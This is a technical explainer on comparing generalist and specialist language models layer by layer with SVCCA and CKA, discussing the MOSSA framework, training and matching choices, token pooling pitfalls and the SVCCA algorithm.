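# Comparing generalist and specialist language models layer by layer with SVCCA and CKA

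## What a comparison with specialist models can show

Researchers can study how a language model organises what it has learned by comparing a generalist model with specialists. The generalist is trained on a mixture of domains, languages or tasks, while each specialist has the same architecture but is trained on only one part of that mixture. Researchers run the same text through the generalist and a specialist, then use a similarity measure to score how alike their internal states are at each layer. They plot the scores against layer number to get a layer profile, which they use to try to work out where in the network the generalist has specialised. Zhao (2025) calls this method Model-Oriented Sub-population and Spectral Analysis (MOSSA) and applies it to text domains, 33 languages and more than 60 language tasks in a University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *A Unified Framework for Decomposing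 Neural Representations and Analyzing Specialization*.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) measure the similarity between two models. SVCCA correlates the models' main directions of variation, and CKA compares their tables of similarities between inputs.

### Layers, hidden states and training

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn. Each layer first applies self-attention, which computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It takes the dot product of a token's query with the key of every token it can attend to, converts the results into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. In a sentence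 about a loan, this can add information from "loan" to the vector for "bank". A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it (a residual connection), so a layer that contributes little leaves the vectors nearly unchanged.

A hidden state is the vector that a layer produces for one token. The first study of generalist and specialist models used the architecture of BERT-base, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. The study of tasks used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A token's hidden state in BERT depends on context from both sides, but in Llama 2 it depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole input.

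A representation matrix holds a model's hidden states at one layer for a few thousand inputs, with $n$ rows, one per input or token, and $d$ columns. Each column holds one neuron's responses across the whole data set, which is how *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines a neuron's representation. When two models are given the same inputs, the rows of their matrices correspond, but the columns do not. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a study of language models trained on grammars, points out that two training runs can arrive at the same computation with the neurons in a different order or the whole space rotated. Subtracting one matrix from the other would therefore be meaningless, and a useful measure has to ignore these differences.

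Pretraining gives a model its general command of language. BERT learns to predict hidden tokens, typically around 15% of the text, while Llama 2 learns to predict the next token. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights, called the parent checkpoint, on a smaller and more specific data set. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each phrased as a request in ordinary language.

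Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation, and 60 specialists would mean 60 full copies. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by keeping a weight matrix $W$ of the parent fixed and learning a correction, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are matrices whose shared dimension, the rank, is small. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, the setting Zhao used for Llama 2, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536. A generalist and specialists made this way are all corrections to the same parent, so much of any similarity between them may come from that parent.

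### The question and the set-up

Comparing a model trained on novels, forum posts, code and court judgments with one trained only on law can help show how the generalist processes judgments. Its hidden states may resemble the law-only model's, or it may process judgments in the same general way as forum posts. If the two models' states are similar, comparing them layer by layer can show where.

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*, put the question formally. Examples come from a distribution $p(X)$ and make up a data set $\mathcal{X} = \{x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}\}$. Binary indicators $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_d$ mark subpopulations: $\pi_i(x) = 1$ if example $x$ has attribute $i$, such as being a legal text, and 0 otherwise. The subset with attribute $i$ is

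$$\mathcal{X}|_{\pi_i} = \{x^{(j)} \mid \pi_i(x^{(j)}) = 1\}.$$

The generalist $E$ is trained on all of $\mathcal{X}$, and the specialist $C_i$ has the same architecture but is trained only on $\mathcal{X}|_{\pi_i}$. The letters stand for "experimental" and "control", by analogy with clinical trials. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is loose. In a trial, researchers calculate a statistic from the outcomes of two groups and know how that statistic is distributed, whereas here the output is a similarity between two models' vectors.

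The procedure has four steps.

1. Define the subpopulations, then train $E$ and one $C_i$ for each subpopulation of interest.
2. Feed the same test inputs from subpopulation $i$ to both models. At each layer $\ell$, collect the hidden states in a matrix $Y_i^{(\ell)}$ for $E$ and a matrix $Z_i^{(\ell)}$ for $C_i$, with matching rows.
3. Compute a score $s(Y_i^{(\ell)}, Z_i^{(\ell)})$ at each layer, where $s$ is SVCCA, CKA or another measure.
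4. Read the pattern of scores across layers and across subpopulations.

The interpretation depends mostly on the fourth step. Zhao assumes that the specialist is the ground truth for how a model should represent its subpopulation, and so takes a high score to mean that the generalist contains something like the specialist. But in the 2022 study, the generalist and specialist started from identical random weights, so their SVCCA score was 1 at every layer before training began. Two models can therefore score high because both have specialised or because neither has changed from its starting weights.

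A low score is also ambiguous. According to Zhao and colleagues, the generalist may handle the domain without storing anything specific to it, or it may lack the capacity to store what the specialist stores. To distinguish these cases, they suggest checking whether the generalist performs acceptably on the domain, though they concede that "acceptable" is subjective. They also say that the whole comparison requires proper control of model size and subpopulation sizes. Otherwise, a difference between $E$ and $C_i$ may come from the amount of training data rather than its breadth.

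### How the method came about

Neuroscientists compared systems by their patterns of activity before researchers applied the idea to language models. They use representational similarity analysis to compare brain areas, individuals and even species. Both Zhao's thesis and the paper that brought CKA to neural networks cite this method as a forerunner.

Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA in 2017, mainly on image classifiers. They compared each layer during training with its own final state and found that lower layers generally settle before higher ones. An appendix reports the same pattern in a recurrent language model. Saphra and Lopez (2019) call *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* the first study of the learning dynamics of neural language models. That overlooks the earlier appendix, but their study went further by comparing a two-layer recurrent model, trained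 on English Wikipedia, with separate models that predicted the next word's part of speech, its semantic category, or the article it came from. They reasoned that if the language model encodes parts of speech, its hidden states should resemble those of a model trained to predict them. These separate models were already specialists, but they differed from the language model in what they predicted, whereas MOSSA's specialists differ in what data they receive.

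*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA. It showed that a family of measures, including canonical correlation, cannot tell representations apart when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are data points. CKA does not have this limitation, and it could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting weights. The paper also compared networks with the same architecture trained on different data sets, and found that their representations were similar in the early layers but not in the later ones. Comparing generalist and specialist models is a similar problem, except that one data set contains the other.

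The first study in the Edinburgh series, by Zhao and colleagues in 2022, used SVCCA on five categories of Amazon reviews. The second, in 2023, examined multilingual models with a factorisation method that handles all languages jointly. In *Layer by Layer* (2024), Zhao, Ziser and Cohen switched to CKA and studied instruction tuning. Zhao's 2025 thesis combines the three studies and names the framework. CKA has also become a standard tool well outside this series, and the 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* counts it among the most widely used measures for comparing neural representations.

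### Why compare models instead of probing one

The established alternative is a probing classifier, or probe. A researcher freezes the model, extracts a layer's hidden states for text labeled with a property such as part of speech, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from those states. If the classifier succeeds, the researcher concludes that the layer encodes the property.

A probe's results are hard to interpret because the classifier also learns. Saphra and Lopez cite earlier evidence that, given enough training examples, a classifier using random word vectors often does better than one using a trained model's intermediate states. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a classifier can do well by memorising each word's usual tag. In their own experiment, the probes' results stayed roughly flat over training, while the language model improved and its hidden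 states changed a good deal. This shows that the probes missed most of what was changing, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns. The results would also stay flat if parts of speech were easy to decode from the start.

Zhao's main complaint about probes is that their metrics differ between tasks, so an accuracy on sentiment analysis can't be compared directly with a quality score on translation. A similarity score runs from 0 to 1 whatever the task and needs no labels. This is convenient, but the common range doesn't by itself make scores comparable across tasks, which has to be checked with separate measurements. A score of 0.8 means the same for sentiment and for translation only if the similarity between unrelated models is about the same on both tasks, and so is the similarity between models that differ only in random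 seed.

In 2019, comparing a model with specialists was faster than probing it, but training the specialists now limits what a study can cover. Saphra and Lopez could run their SVCCA experiments in hours, while the probes took days, because their comparison models were small one-layer networks that they trained once and reused. MOSSA needs a complete language model for every subpopulation. With over 60 specialists to train, Zhao lacked the compute for larger models or other model families, so the study of tasks covers only Llama 2 7B.

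Unlike similarity scores, probes identify the feature they detect. A high CKA score means that two models arrange the inputs in a similar way, but, as *Unraveling Syntax* notes, it does not identify which features they share. A generalist might resemble the law-only model because both represent who owes what to whom, or because both represent sentence length. A probe for sentence length would help to decide between these explanations. Probes also require only one model. The two methods can be combined, as in *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which computes CKA for all 91 pairs of 14 models and checks the results with SVCCA. Before scoring the layers, it uses a probe to find the one at which the correctness of the coming answer becomes detectable. It then scores the layers before and after that point separately.

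A hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Saphra and Lopez raise this as an objection to probes, citing translation systems from which a probe could read the right tense even though the translation came out in the wrong one. The objection also applies to comparisons with specialist models, because a generalist's hidden states can resemble a specialist's at some layer while the later layers make no use of the resemblance.

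### Three meanings of "where specialisation arises"

The last objection points to an ambiguity in the question layer profiles are supposed to answer, "Where does specialisation arise?" This can mean at which layers the generalist resembles the specialist, which MOSSA measures directly. It can also mean which layers training changed most, in which case the natural comparison is between the fine-tuned model and its own parent checkpoint. A third meaning is which layers the specialised behaviour depends on. Answering that requires an intervention, such as removing a layer's contribution and observing how the output changes, because comparing hidden states cannot show this dependence.

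Suppose a developer pretrains a six-layer model and fine-tunes two copies of it. The generalist copy learns ten tasks, including deciding whether a contract clause lets a party terminate the contract. The specialist copy learns only that task. The generalist judges 90% of clauses correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Layer | Similarity of generalist to specialist | Similarity of generalist to parent | Generalist's accuracy without this layer's contribution |
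|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 83% |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 85% |

The generalist's layer 1 resembles the specialist's most, but only because both fine-tuning runs left it almost unchanged from pretraining. The similarity does not reflect legal knowledge, as comparing the specialist with their pretrained parent would have shown. Layer 6 changed most. The generalist learned to produce answers in ten formats there, while the specialist needs only yes or no, so the two models also differ most at this layer. The judgment itself depends on layer 3, where pretraining had already built the connection between "may terminate" and the party it applies to. Fine-tuning hardly changed that connection, but without it the generalist does little better than guess.

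In real models, the layers where a task can be detected can also be far from the layers where fine-tuning has the most visible effect. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares two versions of a robot-control model built on a 32-layer Llama 2, one fine-tuned to output discrete action tokens and the other continuous movements. The average hidden states of the two versions are nearly parallel from layer 16 to layer 28, with cosine similarities of 0.98 or more, and differ most at the last layer, layer 31, with similarities between 0.917 and 0.938. Yet a probe on the continuous version can identify the robot's task with at least 97.7% accuracy by layer 8. The comparison uses averages over 50 images per group of tasks, so it would miss changes that cancel out across images, but the gap between layer 8 and layer 31 is wide.

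According to its abstract, Zhao's thesis "identifies where such specialization arises within model depth". Its evidence is mostly of the first kind, though the study of tasks also uses the parent checkpoint as a second point of reference. The thesis leaves evidence of the third kind to future work, for which it proposes two experiments on Llama 2. One would freeze the early layers and fine-tune only the rest, to see whether the model still performs as well. The other would replace the hidden states that the middle layers produce for one task with those from another task while the model is running.

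## Training the specialists and extracting the hidden states

The meaning of a similarity score depends on what the two models had in common before training. A generalist and a specialist can start from the same random weights, start from the same pretrained model, or come from different developers and share no starting weights.

### Three ways to obtain the models

In the from-scratch design, a researcher makes six copies of one set of random weights and trains one on a mixture of five domains and each of the other five on a single domain. The models differ only in their training data and the resulting updates, so this design comes closest to isolating the effect of breadth. Zhao and colleagues chose it because a pretrained BERT has already learned from many domains, so a model fine-tuned from it would not really be a specialist. The drawback is that a model trained only on 10,000 product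 reviews may organise its layers differently from one trained on trillions of tokens.

Fine-tuning every model from one parent checkpoint takes less compute and is closer to what developers do in practice. In this shared-parent design, the specialist is a general model with extra training in one subject. The comparison can show where fine-tuning on 60 tasks changed the hidden states differently from fine-tuning on one, but not where the abilities that both models inherited from pretraining are located. The parent is a useful third point of comparison and needs no further training.

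A researcher can also download someone else's medical or legal model and compare it with a released general model. High similarity between independent releases can't come from shared starting weights, but low similarity is almost impossible to interpret because the models differ in architecture, tokeniser, data and training recipe. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared four released models from four developers. CKA in the middle layers ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 among the three models in which each token depends only on earlier ones. It was at most 0.11 between any of these and the encoder of FLAN-T5, in which tokens depend on context from both sides. The test used only 24 pairs of concepts, so the exact values are uncertain, but a gap this large could easily hide the effect of domain training.

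Models released separately can still be related. Meta trained Code Llama, a family of programming models, from Llama 2, so comparing the two is a shared-parent comparison.

### Why a shared start makes early layers look alike

Models with the same starting weights begin with a score of 1 at every layer, and the early layers tend to stay similar for longer once training starts, whatever the models are learning. Leaving out normalisation, layer $\ell$ adds a correction to the state it receives:

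$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}; \theta_\ell).$$

Suppose that after some training the two models' weights at layer $\ell$ differ by a small amount $\delta_\ell$. The difference $\Delta_\ell$ between their hidden states for the same token is then approximately

$$\Delta_\ell \approx \Delta_{\ell-1} + \frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial h}\,\Delta_{\ell-1} + \frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial \theta}\,\delta_\ell .$$

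The first two terms carry forward the differences from all the layers below, and the last adds this layer's own. If the embedding table (the list of starting vectors for tokens) is the same in both models, as it normally is with LoRA, then $\Delta_0 = 0$. The difference at layer 12 then comes from the weights of twelve layers, compared with one at layer 1. If every layer contributed an equal amount in an unrelated direction, and the middle term were negligible, the difference at layer 12 would be $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ times that at layer 1. Real contributions can cancel or reinforce each other, so the similarity doesn't have to fall at every layer. But researchers should expect by default that similarity will start near 1 and decline with depth, so this pattern alone is not evidence that the early layers store domain knowledge.

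Starting the models from different random weights removes this inheritance, but similarity may still fall with depth. Zhao and colleagues compared all 45 pairs of ten untrained models with random weights and found that SVCCA was on average 0.139 higher at the first layer than at the last. Between the trained generalist and the Books specialist, the drop was 0.428, and they correctly concluded that depth alone could not explain it. But the generalist and specialist also shared their starting weights, which the untrained models did not, and this could account for some or all of the remaining 0.289.

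### What can and can't be matched

Ideally, the generalist and specialist would differ only in the breadth of their data. They would have processed the same domain examples in the same number of updates, with the same batch size (the number of examples per update), and reached the same loss (prediction error) at the same width. Simple arithmetic rules this out. If a model takes $u$ updates with $b$ examples in each, and a domain makes up a share $p$ of its data, the model processes

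$$N = u \times b \times p$$

examples from that domain, counting repeats. A specialist has $p = 1$, and a generalist trained evenly on five domains has $p = 1/5$. To process the same $N$, the generalist needs five times as many updates or batches five times as large.

In the 2022 study, each domain had 10,000 reviews, and each update used 128 reviews (32 on each of four processors). The table gives three ways to match one pass by the Books specialist.

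| What the researcher matches | Generalist | Books specialist | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books reviews and batch size | 391 updates of 128 | 78 updates of 128 | Generalist has five times the updates |
| Updates and batch size | 78 updates of 128 | 78 updates of 128 | Generalist has processed about 2,000 Books reviews instead of 10,000 |
| Books reviews and updates | 78 updates of 640 | 78 updates of 128 | Generalist has batches five times as large |

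Zhao and colleagues matched the two models on Books reviews and batch size, so the generalist received five times as many updates as the specialist. This makes sense for studying what the additional domains do to a model, but the extra updates also give the generalist's weights more opportunity to move away from their starting values. Training the generalist with larger batches would avoid the extra updates but make each update less noisy, and researchers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which adds another difference. Giving the specialist five times as many passes would equalise the updates, but it would then see each review five times as often and might memorise some of them.

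Early stopping trains each model well for its own validation set, by ending the run when the loss there stops improving, but it doesn't make the two models equally good at the specialist's domain. In the 2022 study, the generalist's validation set covered all five domains, so its training stopped based on average performance, possibly before or after its best point on Books. A researcher can instead pick a checkpoint from each run with the same loss on Books, but the two checkpoints will usually have had different numbers of updates.

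Even when both models have the same width, the specialist can use all 768 dimensions for Books, while the generalist has to fit five domains into the same number. Varying the width shows how much this matters, but it also changes how well the models learn. With 50,000 reviews, the generalist's validation loss was 4.788 at a tenth of the full width and 2.436 at full width. A difference in similarity between those two settings could therefore reflect either capacity or poor training at the smaller width. LoRA rank raises a similar problem, since the generalist's rank-8 corrections have to work for every task and the specialist's for only one.

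The mismatch in training length can be large in the shared-parent design. *Layer by Layer* allowed the generalist up to 100,000 steps of 64 examples each, and each specialist up to 10,000 steps of 16. At those limits, the generalist would process 6.4 million examples and a specialist 160,000. If the generalist's examples were divided evenly over 60 tasks, it would see about 107,000 per task, so it could see fairly close to as many examples of one task as the specialist while taking ten times as many steps. Early stopping and uneven sampling change these figures, but a generalist can still end up further from the parent simply because it trained for longer.

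No single way of matching checkpoints is right, so it is best to save them throughout training and plot the layer profile at least twice, once matching on domain examples and once on domain loss. The second plot requires no further training. If the layer with the highest or lowest similarity differs between the plots, any claim about which layer that is depends on the matching.

### Extra models and a budget

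Comparing a generalist with one specialist gives a single similarity curve and nothing to compare it to. The most useful extra model is the same specialist trained with another random seed, because it shows how similar two models are when their training data are the same, which helps set the ceiling. Specialists for other domains are nearly as useful. If the generalist's hidden states for Books reviews resemble the Electronics specialist's as closely as they resemble the Books specialist's, the resemblance can't be evidence of specialisation in books.

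A random seed may control the starting weights, the order of the training data, or both. Two specialists with different starting weights don't provide a fair ceiling on the similarity between a generalist and a specialist that started from the same weights, and could even be less similar than that pair. A researcher can get a fair ceiling by retraining the specialist from the same starting weights with the data in a different order.

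Another good addition is a small generalist trained on 10,000 reviews drawn evenly from the five domains. It has as much data as a specialist but more variety, so it helps separate the effects of breadth and quantity.

A reasonable budget for five domains is three seeds, with one generalist and five specialists per seed, or 18 models. If every model makes the same number of passes over its data, five specialists together cost about as much to train as one generalist, so the whole set costs about as much as six generalists. For each domain, the three generalists and three specialists form nine pairs. With five domains and 12 layers, that gives

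$$9 \times 5 \times 12 = 540$$

matched scores, meaning scores between a generalist and the specialist for the domain of the test text. If all six models with the same seed start from the same weights, 180 of these scores come from pairs with a shared start and 360 from pairs without one. These two groups need separate profiles, because averaging them would mix inherited similarity with learned similarity.

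The same 18 models also provide 180 scores between specialists for the same domain trained with different seeds, and 2,160 between generalists and specialists for the wrong domain. These scores are not independent measurements, because they reuse the same models. At any one layer, for example, the nine scores for Books compare the same three generalists with the same three specialists.

Using several seeds helps less in the shared-parent design. With LoRA, the seed can change the initial values of the small matrices and the order of the data, but every model still starts from the same parent.

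### Choosing the inputs

The test inputs should come from one subpopulation, and neither model should have trained on them. The 2022 study held out 2,500 reviews per domain. If the test set includes training reviews, the hidden states might reflect memorised text, and the specialist may have memorised more of it than the generalist. If the test set mixes domains, the separation between domains could dominate the score. For example, two models can both separate book reviews from reviews of kitchen equipment while arranging the book reviews quite differently.

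Both models need the same text, including any instruction template, and the researcher should cut long inputs at the same point. The researcher must also switch off dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training, because otherwise the same model would produce different states on two runs. For a model like BERT, the researcher can leave the text unmasked or mask the same words for both models.

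### Which tokens to use

Each input produces one hidden state per token at every layer, and the researcher has to decide how to turn these states into rows of the representation matrix. The researcher can take the last token's state, average over all tokens (mean pooling), or give every token its own row. Zhao's general procedure leaves this choice open.

In a model like Llama 2, the last token's state suits a study of tasks because it can reflect the whole input and the model uses it to predict the first token of its answer. But comparisons that rely on one position can be unreliable. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that mean pooling and max pooling (taking the largest value in each dimension) behaved similarly across model families, while the last token's state could be unstable and varied by model. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025)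 compared four ways of extracting a vector for a word or short phrase and found that averaging over its tokens gave the most consistent results.

Mean pooling also has a problem in models where tokens depend only on earlier ones. Cárdenas Piepereit found that including the first position in the average made almost any two words look identical, with cosine similarity around 1.000 even for random pairs. This happened because the first token's state was so large that it dominated the average regardless of the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) measured the start-of-text token in six models and found that its norm (the length of its vector) jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically in layers 0 to 5. At the same depth, one direction comes to dominate the matrix of token states.

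SVCCA and CKA both subtract each column's average, which would remove the first token's contribution if it were the same in every row. With mean pooling it's the same only when the texts have equal lengths. For a text with $T_i$ tokens, the pooled state is

$$\bar h_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\left(h_{\text{first}} + \sum_{t=2}^{T_i} h_{i,t}\right).$$

Suppose the first token's state has length 1,000 and the others have length 1. The first token contributes a vector of length 20 to the average for a 50-token review and of length 5 for a 200-token review. All the other tokens together contribute less than 1. The resulting matrix mostly reflects review length, and two models with this feature will look very similar even if they represent the content differently. The outsized state appears only from a certain layer onwards, so it can also cause a sudden change in the layer profile that is unrelated to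 specialisation. The simplest solution is to leave the first token out of the average.

Text length also matters because averaging over more tokens cancels more of their individual variation, so longer texts tend to look more alike. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) proposes computing CKA over token positions that both texts have, and reports an average of 0.9997 for 442 pairs of English and French sentences in Mistral-7B. A score that high is not convincing as a measure of shared meaning, because the fifth token of an English sentence often doesn't correspond to the fifth token of its French translation. Such a score could arise if the first token of every sentence has a much larger hidden state than the others.

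The choice of token positions can greatly change a similarity score. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They used CKA to compare the language model's states with an image model's representations of the actual pictures. Averaging the states over the prompt tokens gave a score of 0.184, and averaging over the 128 generated tokens gave 0.410. The average over the generated tokens beat every individual generated token, but the prompt average did no better than the best individual tokens near the end of the prompt. The main results cover only the final layer, so they don't show whether the effect varies with depth.

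Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, came closer to testing a pattern across layers. They grouped similar layers within 13 language models to decide which layers to remove, using cosine similarity for nine of the models and CKA for the other four. Their method worked worst on Mistral-7B, one of the nine, where 5% of token positions accounted for 68.4% of the variation across positions, compared with 14–16% in models with standard attention. When they switched to CKA over every token, the compressed model's perplexity fell from 32.16 to 29.86 (lower is better). The improvement is uncertain because the standard deviations were 1.20 and 1.87 over a few runs, and part of it may come from the change of metric rather than the use of every token. They attribute the problem to Mistral's sliding-window attention, which limits how far back a token can attend, but this is doubtful because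 the original Mistral 7B has a window of 4,096 tokens and their inputs had only 128. Still, averages need care when a few positions account for most of the variation.

Two pooling methods can give different results without one containing more information. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested how well single directions in the hidden states separated texts with and without a given property. For sentiment, mean pooling was better than the last token in all three models by 0.006 to 0.015, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the differences were not statistically significant. Applying the last token's direction to every token and taking the highest score was worse in every case. The last token can therefore provide about as much usable information as the average, even though its direction doesn't work well at other positions. A similarity measure depends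 on how the states are arranged as well as on what a classifier can extract from them, so the pooling method has to be the same for both models and all layers.

None of these studies compares a generalist with specialists, so they establish a risk without showing how much a particular profile would change. A researcher can check this with little extra compute by saving both the last token's state and the average state during the same run, then plotting both profiles. If the claimed transition occurs at layer 10 in one profile and layer 18 in the other, neither layer should count as the location of specialisation.

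### Treating every token as a row

Using every token preserves details that an average removes, and it lets a researcher score different kinds of words separately, as Zhao and colleagues did for general and domain-specific vocabulary. But it also gives common words a lot of influence over the score. In Zhao and colleagues' Books data, general words occurred 7,696 times on average and domain-specific words 75 times, so the score for all words was almost the same as the score for general words. Sampling a fixed number of occurrences of each word would reduce this imbalance.

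Researchers combine the tokens in different ways. *Unraveling Syntax* puts every token from the evaluation corpus into one matrix, so the score depends on differences between texts as well as within them. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which studies how instructions placed before a user's question affect a model, computes CKA over the tokens of each question and averages the results over 100 questions, so the score depends only on differences within each question. The two procedures would give different scores for two models that represent the grammar of each sentence similarly but differ in which sentences they represent as similar to each other.

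A large number of tokens also makes a study look more precise than it is. If 2,500 reviews have 100 tokens each, the matrix has 250,000 rows, but tokens from the same review share a topic, an author and much of their context. Survey statisticians use a simple formula for this kind of grouped data. With $n$ observations in groups of $m$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between members of the same group, the effective sample size for estimating an average is

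$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the 250,000 tokens are equivalent to about 23,000 independent ones, and with $\rho = 0.5$, to about 5,000. The formula doesn't apply exactly to SVCCA or CKA, but any uncertainty estimate that treats tokens as independent has the same problem. To estimate how much a score would vary with different text, a researcher should resample whole reviews rather than individual tokens.

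Storage can also affect whether to save one vector per review or one per token. For 2,500 reviews, saving one 768-number vector per review at each of 12 layers takes about 92 megabytes per model, at four bytes per number. Saving a vector for every token, at 100 tokens per review, takes about 9.2 gigabytes. Usama and Jung ran the every-token version only on Mistral-7B because of how much memory it needed.

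### Which part of the layer to measure

Residual connections make each hidden state a running total, known as the residual stream. A researcher can compare these totals or just what a particular layer added to them.

Suppose two models' running totals share a component of length 10, and the current layer adds a vector of length 1 to each, at right angles to the shared component and to the other model's addition. The cosine similarity between the totals is $100/101$, or about 0.99, while the similarity between the additions is 0. Comparing residual streams measures how alike the models' accumulated states are, which is what a layer profile usually measures. Comparing the separate outputs is better for finding where a difference enters the network, but it can exaggerate the difference's importance, since two additions may be completely different and still too small to matter.

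Each layer keeps most of what it receives, so scores at neighbouring layers are far from independent. Usama and Jung found that 590 of the 630 pairs of layers in SmolLM3-3B had a CKA of at least 0.8. If a generalist's layer 10 is that similar to its own layer 20, a high score between the two models at layer 10 is weak evidence of any similarity specific to that layer.

Normalisation complicates the choice further. Llama 2 normalises each state before passing it to an attention or feed-forward step, by dividing the vector by its typical size and multiplying each dimension by a learned weight $g_j$:

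$$\hat h_j = \frac{g_j\,h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}}.$$

If the researcher extracts hidden states before normalisation, tokens with very large states have more influence on the similarity score. Normalisation largely removes these differences in size, but its learned weights give some dimensions more influence than others. The next step uses the normalised state, while the residual stream carries the unnormalised state forward. Either can be reasonable if the researcher uses it consistently.

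BERT normalises the running total after each step, so its layer outputs are already normalised, while Llama 2 leaves the total unnormalised until the end. The Hugging Face library, which both the 2022 and 2024 Edinburgh studies used, returns Llama's final hidden state after the last normalisation but the earlier ones unnormalised. If a researcher plots the 32 states as returned, only the last will be normalised, so a sudden change at layer 32 may come from the software's output format.

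### Different tokenisers, widths and depths

Models trained from the same parent share a tokeniser, and a researcher training from scratch should use one tokeniser for all the models. With separate tokenisers, the law-only model might treat "indemnification" as one token while the generalist splits it into four. In matrices with one row per token, the two models' rows would then no longer correspond.

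Independently released models often use different tokenisers, so their token states may not match row for row. Taking one state per text, either the last token's or an average over all tokens, solves this problem. *Convergence Without Understanding* uses the last input token to compare models with different tokenisers. *LinguaMap* (2026), a study of multilingual models, uses mean pooling to compare translations that split into different numbers of tokens. For word-level comparisons, a researcher can average the states of each word's tokens in each model, so that each row represents the same word in both.

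Different widths are less of an obstacle, because SVCCA and CKA need the two matrices to have the same number of rows but not the same number of columns. A model with 2,048 dimensions can therefore be compared with one that has 4,096. The expected score for unrelated models can still change with width, so scores from different pairs of models are not necessarily comparable.

Models with different numbers of layers have no obvious layer-by-layer match. The core models in *Convergence Without Understanding* have between 18 and 42 layers, and its layer analysis uses five evenly spaced points in each. This assumes that the halfway point of an 18-layer model corresponds to the halfway point of a 42-layer one. A researcher can avoid that assumption by comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other, which takes 756 scores for the shallowest and deepest of those models. In the resulting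 grid, a generalist's layer 9 might best match a specialist's layer 15.

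## Measuring similarity with SVCCA

SVCCA takes the representation matrices of two models at one layer and returns a number between 0 and 1. It drops the directions in each matrix with little variation, then measures how well linear combinations of what remains in one model match linear combinations in the other. Raghu and colleagues treat a layer as the subspace spanned by its neurons' columns, meaning all linear combinations of those columns.

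Comparing subspaces can reveal features that two models share even when no individual neurons match. Suppose two neurons in one model carry independent features $a$ and $b$ of equal variance, and two neurons in another carry $a+b$ and $a-b$. No correlation between a neuron in the first model and one in the second is stronger than 0.71. But each pair of features consists of linear combinations of the other pair, so the subspaces are identical and SVCCA is 1.

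### The algorithm

Let $Y$ be the generalist's matrix and $Z$ the specialist's, with $n$ matching rows.

1. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean from that column. Constant offsets then have no effect on the score.

2. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of each centred matrix:
$$Y = U_Y \Sigma_Y V_Y^\top.$$
The columns of $V_Y$ are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, ordered from most variation to least. The diagonal of $\Sigma_Y$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and the variance along direction $j$ is $\sigma_j^2/(n-1)$. Column $j$ of $U_Y$ gives the position of every input along that direction, rescaled so that the column has length 1.

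3. Keep the smallest number of directions $k_Y$ that holds 99% of the variance:
$$\frac{\sum_{j \le k_Y} \sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j} \sigma_j^2} \ge 0.99.$$
Choose $k_Z$ for the specialist in the same way. Write $\hat U_Y$ and $\hat U_Z$ for the first $k_Y$ columns of $U_Y$ and the first $k_Z$ columns of $U_Z$.

4. Use canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to compare the kept subspaces. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation that any combination of the generalist's kept directions can have with any combination of the specialist's:
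$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(\hat U_Y a,\ \hat U_Z b).$$
The second, $\rho_2$, is the highest correlation among combinations that are uncorrelated with the first pair. The process continues until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

5. Average the canonical correlations:
$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(Y,Z) = \frac{1}{\min(k_Y,k_Z)} \sum_i \rho_i .$$

The kept columns have length 1 and are uncorrelated with each other, so step 4 doesn't require a search. The canonical correlations are the singular values of the small matrix $\hat U_Y^\top \hat U_Z$. They are also the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024, *Canonical Correlation Analysis*). A correlation of 1 means that the subspaces share a direction, and 0 means that the directions in that pair are perpendicular.

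SVCCA does not use the singular values after step 3, so a direction with 60% of the variance counts as much as one with 0.1% if both are kept.

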